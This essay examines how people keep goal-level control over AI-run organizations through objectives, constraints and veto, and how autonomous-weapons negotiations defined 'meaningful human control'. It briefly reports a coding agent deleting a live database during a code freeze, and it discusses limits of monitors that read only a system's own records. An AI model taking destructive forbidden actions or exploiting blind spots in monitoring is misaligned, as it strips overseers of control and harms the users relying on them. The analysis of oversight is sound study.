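# Human Control of AI-Run Organizations Through Goals, Limits and Veto

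## What it means to control goals and not operations

Someone has goal-level control of an organization when they set its objectives, limit what it may do and can refuse or stop its actions, but do not do its work and may be unable to. Ministers, trustees and shareholders have long had roughly this kind of control over people who knew more than they did. In a parcel company, for example, AI systems might make nearly all the operating decisions while people still carry the boxes. The systems quote prices, plan routes, book vans and drivers by the hour, negotiate with fuel suppliers and answer complaints. The owner can set the company's goals, forbid certain actions and shut the whole company down. But she could not run it herself for even a day, because it depends on thousands of small decisions each morning, she does not know why a particular van went to a particular depot, and the dispatchers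 who would have known left years ago.

A person who controls an AI-run organization's goals but not its operations is formally in charge. How much control she actually has depends on the goals she sets, the limits she imposes and her power to veto decisions. Any of these can fail while still seeming to her to work.

### Objective, constraint, veto

An objective is a result that the overseer (the person or body with goal-level control, here the owner) tells the organization to achieve. She must be able to state it and later check whether it happened. "Deliver within two days for under four pounds a parcel" meets both requirements. "Be a company people trust" may be closer to what she wants, but she will struggle to tell when the company has achieved it.

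A constraint is a limit, fixed in advance, on what the organization may do in pursuit of the objective. For example, no driver may work more than ten hours, and no contract above a certain sum may go out without her signature. To bind, a constraint must make the forbidden act either impossible or so visible and damaging to the violator that it seldom happens. Writing the rule down is not enough to do either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The freeze was a rule, but the agent evidently still had the means to break it.

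A veto is the power to refuse a proposed action or stop one under way. It is harder to use than goals or limits, because the person who holds it has to know what she is refusing, act before the harm occurs, and be able to withstand the consequences of refusing.

Knowledge is the part of control that organizations can most easily fake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly written the slogan. Seven people reportedly handled the campaign in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without anyone submitting it for approval. The company had many opportunities to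 veto the campaign, but nobody knew enough to use them.

The timing of checks is easier to work out, and Li and colleagues give a formula for it. Suppose each unit of work (for a coding agent, one round of editing, testing and retrying) is correct with probability at least p, provided everything before it was correct. Then a run of L units is entirely correct with probability at least p^L. To keep that bound at or above a target τ, an owner can leave at most ln τ / ln p units between checks, rounded down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, that allows 13 units. With a target of 0.9, it allows only two, so the owner is again inspecting nearly everything. The bound is cautious because later steps often repair earlier mistakes. But some acts can't be undone, so Li and colleagues also want a check before every irreversible step, whatever the spacing elsewhere.

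The owner of a company that delivers a city's medicines will hesitate to shut it down because of the harm to the city, and the more the city depends on the company, the longer she will hesitate.

### Control as getting what one sets out to get

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of what people are trying to achieve, whereas most writing on "loss of control" to AI concerns people's inability to restrain a system. On their definition, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. A person who plans to win the lottery doesn't control the outcome even if they win, because the plan would not work reliably.

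Under this definition, the parcel owner can be in control without understanding any of the routes. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that does not decide how a driver brakes or lifts a box out of the van, yet can get its parcels delivered in the time it allotted. The driver has operational control, which means deciding or carrying out the individual actions, while the company has control at the level of goals. Any claim about who is in control therefore has to specify the goal, because the same parcel owner may reliably get punctual deliveries and have no control over how the company treats its drivers.

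They then name four requirements, one of which is the ability to set and reset goals. If an owner cannot revise a goal, the company will keep pursuing it after circumstances change and it no longer makes sense. Chin and colleagues worry in particular about organizations that let AI systems draft the strategy. Such systems tend to favour what is easy to count over a short period, such as revenue growth or market share. The stated objectives can then drift away from what the organization values without any single decision being clearly wrong, and the owner ends up announcing goals she no longer chooses.

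Control also requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening, over and over, as a thermostat and boiler do for a room. The parcel company has two such loops, running at very different speeds. The systems watch the roads and reroute vans by the minute, while the owner reads reports, compares them with her objectives and intervenes perhaps once a month. Her loop can fail at any stage. Her figures may be out of date, she may be unable to decide, or her order may arrive too late. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for that person to follow, who faces too many options and so does nothing. They call this failure predictable, which seems right because whoever designed the job could have foreseen it.

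The third condition, requisite variety, means that a regulator needs many possible responses to hold results steady against many kinds of disturbance. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, and in particular from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. No column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator who always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance. With nine rows and three columns, even the best play leaves at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes can never be less than the variety of disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's moves.

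Klarna, a payments company, learned this in customer service. Its AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. It settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for people. Chin and colleagues report that quality then fell badly, especially on unusual cases, and that the company went back to hiring people. The assistant had too few ways to respond to the rare cases.

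Three levers can do more to control a whole company than their number suggests, for two reasons. First, the company's systems handle the variety of the roads, so the owner only has to match the variety of ways the company itself can go wrong. Second, refusing a proposal always has the same outcome, which is that nothing happens, so one lever can block any number of bad proposals. This breaks Ashby's condition that no column in the table repeats an outcome, but he extends the law to cover such tables, and the more repeats there are, the less variety the regulator needs. Vetoes are good for preventing unwanted actions but poor for achieving goals, since refusing a proposal doesn't deliver a parcel.

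*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the reference site Principia Cybernetica, gives a counterexample. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment. This suggests that crude control can work if the controller can act often and each mistake does little harm, but owners of large companies are seldom in either position.

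The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole and do not cancel one another out. Chin and colleagues give the example of one manager who keeps dismissing staff to cut costs while another at the same company keeps hiring to raise output. Limits can stop the parts from working against each other, but each limit also removes moves that the organization might need, so the owner cannot maximize both obedience and competence. For example, an owner who forbids all night driving protects the drivers but loses the only response that would have cleared the backlog after a snowstorm.

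A weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goals judge what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so an owner who asks only for what the systems were going to deliver anyway will score very well. A stricter test is to change the goal to something the systems would not otherwise have pursued and see whether the new result follows.

### Control before the event, oversight after it

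Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" more narrowly, to mean operational measures that prevent a failure before or during an event. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A speed limiter fitted to a van is control, while a monthly review of accident reports is oversight. They proposed the distinction because laws and standards, including the European Union's AI Act, require "human oversight" without settling what it is. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe similar trouble with the related phrase "meaningful human control" since the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons.

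By this usage, much of what the parcel owner does is oversight, including setting objectives, which is policy. A constraint that software enforces is control. Her veto is control if she uses it before the act and oversight if she uses it after, so faster systems alone can turn her veto from control into oversight.

Control and oversight have different prerequisites. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person able to judge on the spot. Engineers routinely set such limits for narrow, well-understood machines such as fuel injectors, which run too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood hold that nobody can design adequate limits in advance if the context shifts or the range of possible actions is open. A parcel company falls in between, because it can easily formalize working hours but not fair treatment of customers. Oversight needs someone who understands the system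 well enough to recognize a failure and, if the aim is to intervene, has time to do so. A second reviewer can catch what a tired first reviewer missed, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them understands what a failure would look like. Oversight after the event can correct a failure only if someone can reverse the damage without too much expense or difficulty, as a bank can with some fraudulent payments.

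Manheim and Homewood also insist that in some settings no arrangement for human supervision is adequate, a point the word "supervision" tends to hide. Having a person in the loop does not show that an arrangement is adequate. Whoever deploys the system has to argue, for each risk, that the arrangement is good enough.

Suppose an owner reads one report a year and her company reliably meets every goal she sets. She is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, but only overseeing the company by Manheim and Homewood's. Their narrower definition captures whether she could have stopped a bad decision if one had come up, which the results she ultimately cares about don't show.

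### The right to decide and the power to decide

Economists analyzed much of the owner's problem long before anyone proposed letting software run a company. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the organization's decisions and goes to whoever has the information.

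Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent who works for her. The possible projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some are so bad that picking one at random would be unwise. The principal investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project is worth. The agent does the same with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average. The number α, which is above zero and at most one, measures how closely their interests agree. Doing nothing is worth zero.

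If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and gets B, whatever the agent recommends. If she does not know and the agent does, the agent proposes its own favourite, she approves it, and she gets αB. If neither knows, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, her expected gain is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Take B = 100 and e = 0.9, and let the principal go from being informed half the time to never being informed:

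| Agreement of interests | Gain when E = 0.5 | Gain when E = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8 | 86 | 72 |
| α = 0.2 | 59 | 18 |

She has the same formal authority to overrule anything in all four cells. When the agent's goals mostly match hers, she loses 14 by knowing nothing, which a busy person might well accept. When they don't, she loses 41, more than two thirds of what she had.

The table holds the agent's effort fixed. In the full model, the agent investigates harder when the principal investigates less, because she is then less likely to overrule it, and this gain in initiative is Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating. It would improve the bottom row only slightly, since even an agent that always learned the payoffs would raise the 18 only to 20. It is also unclear how far this half of the model applies to AI systems, whose diligence probably does not depend on a fear of being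 overruled.

An uninformed principal approves the agent's favourite because α is above zero. Approval is worth αB to her on average, and refusal is worth nothing. She still holds the veto, but she has no reason to use it as long as she is uninformed.

That conclusion depends on proposals being harmless at worst. Aghion and Tirole also consider the case where one of the projects the agent might propose would lose the owner money. If the agent can produce evidence that she can verify, she can withhold approval until it has ruled out the harmful project. She can use her veto this way without knowing which project is best. If the agent can offer only its word, she has to decide without proof. Suppose the agent's favourite project pays her B with probability α and otherwise costs her L. Approving it is worthwhile on average if αB exceeds (1 − α)L. If B is 100, she should accept a possible loss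 of up to 400 when α is 0.8, but only up to 25 when α is 0.2. Few owners would accept even a 20% chance of losing 400 if that loss would ruin them.

Several ordinary conditions push real authority towards the agent. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. Urgent decisions get little or no review. If the agent can start without permission and stopping it is expensive, the principal steps in only when the damage would exceed that expense. An AI-run company is likely to meet all these conditions at once, with more decisions than anyone can read, little time for each, and commitments already made by the time the owner hears of them. A principal who rarely intervenes may still have real authority, though this can be hard to see from outside for years. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who rubber-stamps decisions from one who is informed, deliberately lets small matters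 pass and overrules the agent on large ones.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers still make the final decision. The parcel owner, for example, chooses among three depot sites without having seen the other forty.

### Measures that stand in for goals

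Overseers who cannot watch the work judge it by proxy measures, which are quantities used to judge whether an organization has met an objective. A proxy measure is rarely the objective itself, so an organization can satisfy the measure while missing the objective. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel, and it still counts as delivered. Chin and colleagues compare this with the real case of Wells Fargo, a bank accused of pressing its staff so hard on the number of accounts per customer that they opened many fake ones.

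Better measures help, up to a point. The company could require a photograph of the parcel on the doorstep, but the driver could photograph the parcel and then take it away. A customer's complaint eventually exposes the trick, but it is useful to the owner only if it reaches her by some route other than the systems whose work she is judging.

### Where the overseer's information comes from

An owner who sees only steady results learns little about how her company achieved them. Ashby compares two water baths, each tested for a day against similar disturbances. The better one is the one whose temperature record doesn't show which disturbances it met, just as passengers with a good pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is rough. A well-run parcel company would deliver on time through fuel shortages and strikes, and its owner could not learn from the delivery figures about the shortages or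 how the systems got round them. The systems might have paid more for fuel or pressured the drivers.

She could ask for the full logs instead, but they may not be enough. Li and colleagues prove that if two possible histories leave exactly the same record, and the system strayed from its goal in only one of them, nobody who reads the record alone can certify both cases correctly. Adding more monitors who read the same record doesn't help. The stolen parcel and the delivered one both appear as a scan at the right address, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the record.

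The principal also cannot count on the agent to volunteer information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gains by making her investigation easier only if her preferred project would give the agent a fraction of its own best payoff that is greater than e, the agent's chance of being informed. In the example, e is 0.9, so the fraction has to be above nine tenths. When their interests diverge, the principal's right to overrule the agent gives it a reason to tell her less.

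Four questions follow, and they apply to a general staff or a central bank as well as to the parcel company:

1. Could the overseers state the goal, and measure whether the organization reached it and not just its proxy?
2. Did the limits bind, or could the organization break them cheaply and unseen?
3. Did the veto come in time, from someone who understood the proposal and could afford to refuse it?
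4. Did the overseers learn what was happening from anyone but those they oversaw?

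## The autonomous-weapons talks: how much control is "meaningful"?

Governments have argued since 2014 over how much a person must do for a weapon that finds its own targets to count as under human control. Such a weapon typically searches an area, compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description, such as the radar signals of an air-defence battery, and attacks whatever matches. The officer who launches it chooses the description, the area and the hour, and may be able to call it back, but nobody picks the particular battery. She has goal-level control and very little else, so the people debating these weapons had to work out what she must know and be able to do.

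### A phrase aimed at the button-presser

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in response to a British promise that people would always control British weapons. A government could keep that promise by seating one person at a console. Article 36 argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, with no awareness of the situation, does not control the attack in any substantive sense, so it added the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases.

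In a November 2013 memorandum for diplomats, the group listed what it wanted instead. The people who plan and launch an attack must know what is in the target area, why the system proposed that object as a target, what the mission is for, and what immediate and later effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive step to begin the attack. Those who assess the information and act on it must answer for the result. The Starbucks Korea managers took a positive step when they approved a campaign, but they did so without reading the information in the attachments.

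In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre noted that people who agreed on the phrase disagreed about what it required and whether it added anything to the existing law of war. They also tested the phrase against older weapons. A bomber crew over a German city at night in 1943 knew little about what lay below, and many bombs landed miles from the aim point. Under a strict reading of the phrase, that crew lacked meaningful control, although its bombs had no autonomy. Guided weapons took over the steering from people but landed much closer to the intended target.

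Horowitz and Scharre's version has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They have enough information to judge whether the action is lawful, given the target, the weapon and the context. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure that their control is effective. Words like "enough" and "effective" are open to dispute. But the third part matters to anyone who directs an organization without running it, because it treats work done months before an attack, by people who will not be there, as part of controlling the attack.

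### Most of the people in control never touch the weapon

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher, studied how armed forces choose their targets. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she examined an ordinary air strike and found that control was spread across a large staff. She thought the debate misrepresented war because diplomats tended to imagine one person and one weapon.

NATO's targeting cycle has six phases. The commander first turns political leaders' aims and restrictions into military objectives. Analysts find and study possible targets. Specialists match a munition to each target and estimate how many civilians it may harm, with lawyers advising along the way. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them. Crews plan and fly the mission. Afterwards, assessors judge whether the attack achieved its purpose.

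By the time an F-16 pilot takes off to strike a target planned in this way, other people have chosen the aim point and the weapon. The pilot releases the bomb from miles away, and it steers itself by satellite to coordinates someone else supplied. Cloud may hide the target completely. If meaningful control must belong to the person who fires, this pilot barely has it, yet few people would call the strike uncontrolled. Ekelhof argues that the organization has control, and each person in it holds a part.

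This is only partly encouraging for the owner of an AI-run company. Shared control of this kind works because the people at each step understand their own part and the others can question them. A lawyer who doubts that a building is a barracks can ask the analyst how she knows. If software takes over the analyst's work, the lawyer loses the person he used to ask, even if the approval steps stay the same.

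*Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that proposed people as targets. Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential targets in the first phase of the war, with a reported error rate of 10%. Officers still approved the strikes, so they formally held a veto, but they often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. At that pace, one officer gets through 180 names an hour, about 18 of them mistakes, and has no time to consult anything except the system that proposed them.

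### Two conditions that do not mention operating anything

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to say what makes control meaningful. They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems of people, machines and institutions, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful control.

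They call one of these conditions tracking. A system meets it by responding to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Suppose a commander wants to attack soldiers who are fighting and spare those who surrender. A weapon that homes on body heat fails the condition because it would still attack soldiers who had raised a white flag. The owner who changes her company's goal to see whether the results follow is testing for tracking. But she can test only the reasons she has thought to state, and tracking also requires the company to respond to relevant reasons she hasn't stated.

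The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A minister who accepts the blame without understanding the weapon does not meet the condition, and neither does an engineer who fully understands it but sees its use as someone else's responsibility.

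Neither condition requires anyone to steer. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio built on this in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), a paper about cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. They rank reasons by how close each is to the vehicle's movements. "Proximal" reasons concern what to do now, such as braking or steering left round a cyclist. "Distal" reasons are plans and purposes, such as getting home by six or, more broadly, reducing road deaths, and they need not belong to anyone in the car.

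A driver who is steering the car herself can act on all her near reasons and still defeat her plan to get home safely by overtaking in anger. An automated car that kept to the plan would track this more distant reason better than she does. On this account, people can control a system without operating it, and sometimes have more control than an operator does.

Distant reasons, however, leave many choices open. A smooth drive and a terrifying one can both get the passenger home by six, and whoever or whatever chooses between them is deciding something the passenger cares about. People's distant reasons may also conflict, as when the passenger wants speed and the road authority wants caution. Tracking cannot settle whose reasons the car ought to follow, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. In a company, the owner would have to rank her goals before she finds out which of them conflict.

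### Does anyone have to understand the work?

Whether tracing is possible in an organization whose work nobody understands depends on what a person has to understand. If the person must follow how the system reaches each decision, no one can meet the condition for a large AI system, and no one ever met it for a big ministry either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the person know the system's capabilities and likely effects, which people often know without knowing the mechanism. The F-16 pilot cannot explain the code in the bomb's guidance unit but knows roughly how far from the aim point the bomb tends to land. Doctors have for decades prescribed drugs because they worked in trials, with only a poor idea of why they worked.

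Knowledge of this sort comes from testing, and it holds only while the system stays the same and operates in conditions like those of the tests. That is mostly true of a bomb falling on fixed coordinates, but not of an organization that picks its own intermediate goals, updates its own methods and faces competitors who adapt to it, so last year's record is a less reliable guide to next year. Someone could still satisfy tracing by knowing in which conditions the record stops being reliable and forbidding the organization to operate in them, though fewer people have that skill than are willing to sign.

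The responsibility half of the condition is easy to fake, because an organization can always find somebody to accept responsibility. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent and so protects the people who built the system. The phrase "in a position to understand" creates a similar risk, since a company can appoint someone who could study the system but never does.

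One argument would make understanding much less important. It holds that an autonomous weapon is will-extending, meaning that it carries out a decision its user has already made, at a time and place the user could not reach. A standing order at a bank likewise extends the account holder's will when it pays the rent while she sleeps. Michael Robillard defended a closely related view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), arguing that such a weapon makes no genuine decisions because its designers and programmers made them earlier. The argument has some force, because a frightened soldier has reasons of his own, including revenge, and a machine that stays within the commander's limits may extend her will more faithfully than he does.

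The best reply is that a person's will extends only to what she has specified. Article 36 (2024) attributes the legal and ethical problems with these weapons to the user not choosing or knowing the specific target, or exactly when and where force will be applied. If a bus full of children matches the stored description of a troop carrier, the commander did not will the attack on it. A standing order carries out the bank customer's will because she fixed the payee and the amount. If she had instructed the bank to "pay whoever deserves it", the payments would reflect the bank's judgement, even though she had signed the instruction.

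A defender can answer that artillery crews do not know whom their shells will hit. They do know where and when the shells will land, so the comparison favours weapons with tight limits on area and time. The United Nations talks eventually drew a similar distinction. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the last day of the September 2026 session, the Chair distinguished between a set of targets that the attackers have picked, such as a particular formation, and a category within which the system determines what to attack. A weapon can still fit the group's description of an autonomous one if the attackers choose only the category.

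For companies, too, the strength of the argument depends on the instruction. A system told to "deliver this parcel to this address by Friday" has little left to decide, while one told to "make the company more valuable" has to decide nearly everything.

### What the United Nations text requires

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that act by consensus, so one determined government can block the rest. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as states commented. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not use the word "meaningful". It requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, and lists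 measures by which states should ensure it:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly modify the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for instance by learning as it goes.
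- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Almost all of this is goal-level control. People fix the objective and keep the system from rewriting it, they set limits, and they may hold a veto. The list does not require a person to select the target. The "and/or" also lets a state omit the veto. A weapon that destroys itself after two hours meets that provision even if nobody can reach it during that time. The text does not put a number on any limit, so an area could be a hilltop or a province.

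The group's drafts also kept changing how well people must understand these weapons. An early version required states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The Chair later removed the passage, and the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked him to restore it, arguing that control is not meaningful without those qualities. Article 36 (2025) similarly criticized an earlier draft for not clearly requiring users to understand a system and its potential effects where they use it.

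The wording returned in the draft report that the Chair circulated in July 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the weapon's operation. The ICRC wanted to keep the wording because the law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit, and an attacker needs a predictable weapon to obey that rule. A later revision, which the Chair explained in another United Nations transcript, extended the predictability requirement from the weapon's operation to its effects.

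Certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes during the final week, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the group's final report contains none of the four terms. The final report also omits the earlier references to design and development and the mention of ethical considerations.

| Version | What it required people to understand |
|---|---|
| Early rolling text | Effects predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible |
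| December 2025 | Testing, guidance and training, so that people understand capabilities, limits and effects |
| July 2026 draft report | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability restored |
| 3 September 2026 draft | The same terms, with added explanation, but understanding only has to be possible |
| Final report, September 2026 | The four terms gone; use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |

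The change from understanding to the possibility of understanding was deliberate. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that when the Chair presented the draft of 3 September, he said that understanding was difficult to ensure and that the text would instead ensure that the matter could be understood. He was right that no government can guarantee what an officer understands, but it can examine her before it gives her the weapon, as it examines pilots. The final wording matches the weaker half of the tracing condition, which an organization can satisfy by providing a manual, even if nobody reads it. The Chair still presented this possibility of understanding as the basis for all the measures against risk when he summarized the report a week later for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

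The report also had to define an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), quotes its description of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The June 2026 draft had still required the components to be "functionally integrated", as a launcher is with its missile. Sari thinks the new wording is looser. In a network of sensors and software, different components may identify targets on different days, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. Anyone who tries to put limits on "the system" in a company where dozens of AI agents pass work to one another will face the same difficulty.

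Lavender would probably fall outside the description, since a person intervened before each strike. A 2024 draft also covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 supported that clause as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 text does not include the clause.

### Whether control has to be constant or direct

The United States has never accepted the word "control" as the standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input at the time than a munition circling over a city. The Lieber Institute article reports that in March 2026 the American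 delegation rejected the term "human control" in the draft and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

In practice the two standards are closer than the dispute over wording suggests. Directive 3000.09 also calls for weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further input from the operator. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These limits and vetoes are broadly similar to those in the UN text. The two sides disagree mostly about who may decide that a particular arrangement is good enough, and the United States holds that this is up to the government that owns the weapon.

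By 2025 the Chair was asking states whether control has to be direct, a question Human Rights Watch (2025) addressed in its reply to him. Few governments thought it did. At the end of the September 2026 session, Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC wants a binding treaty and agrees with Türkiye on little else in this area, but it told the same session that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that debate, the ICRC said that people have to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

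An officer can control a weapon's effects without watching it if she knows what is in the area, how long the weapon will fly and what it reacts to. If she doesn't, watching adds little. The ICRC therefore regarded the listed limits as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, and objected when the Chair's suggestions dropped the limit on the number of engagements. Canada replied that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference and said that states should decide for themselves what form control takes. Bangladesh's delegate worried that once the text allowed "indirect" control, human involvement could become merely remote or procedural. This extends the original complaint about the button-presser to people further from the weapon.

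Israel supported changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" because applying "human" to both nouns could be read as requiring continuing human control. In Human Rights Watch's statement to the delegates, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged them to attach "human" to both nouns, but the change was adopted. Britain's delegate had argued for it because human mechanisms are only one kind of control over a weapon, and limits built into the machine are another. The same is true of any organization, but the final phrase no longer makes clear how much of the control has to be human.

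Singapore raised the most practical objection to a continuing veto, a proposed requirement that people stay able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. Its delegate gave the example of an autonomous air-defence system facing threats that arrive in seconds. The delegate argued that no person could intervene meaningfully in that time, so the requirement was impossible to carry out, and that it also contradicted the idea of autonomy.

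None of this became law in 2026, and for now the limits in the September report bind only governments that choose to follow them. The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States gave the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument, and JURIST, a legal news service, reports that they will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a Reuters report published by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within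 two years* (2026).

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

American soldiers had already operated a weapon much like the one in Singapore's example. Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar and software track and classify objects in the air. Depending on the mode, it either recommends an attack or launches one unless the crew stops it, so the crew always has a veto. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

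On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would therefore threaten the battery itself. The British inquiry found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor contact with anyone who could see more of the airspace. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

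The other aircraft, an American F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, which served as a crude veto over all firing. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, not knowing that standby was the only check still in place. Nobody ordered the system to fire, but it was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired at what turned out to be a false track. The missiles hit the F/A-18.

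In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, its main target, in nine engagements. It criticized the equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft, the poor communication between batteries and the rest of the force, and the way crews used the system. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time for anything else. But in 2003 there were few missiles, and friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days.

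Those figures explain much of why the crews did not use their veto. The task force estimated that the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so the software classified friendly aircraft correctly almost every time. But real threats were very rare, and two of the eleven engagements (nine missiles and two aircraft), or about 18%, were mistakes. A crew that had watched the system classify aircraft correctly for weeks had good reason to trust it, but trusted it far too much when it was about to fire.

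John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, investigated the human factors after the war and published his conclusions in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed two decisions the Army had made long before 2003. It had automated as much as it could without asking whether people could do the work that remained, and it had then assumed that an automated system needs less training. Crews rehearsed fixed drills and had little practice judging when the software might be wrong, although earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley thinks supervising an automated system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to notice a rare failure after long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

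The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing software, displays and training to make that possible. This partly answers Singapore's objection. A crew with seconds to stop a ballistic missile cannot do much more than choose the mode beforehand. But waiting another minute might have saved the Tornado's crew, and the officer on 2 April needed only to know which mode his system was in.

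## Nuclear war plans: civilians set the aims, officers chose the targets

While the Patriot crews had about a minute to overrule their software, American presidents had years to direct their country's plan for nuclear war, and they commanded the officers who wrote it. Even so, the historian William Burr reports in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2018) that Dwight Eisenhower said the first version "frighten[ed] the devil out of me".

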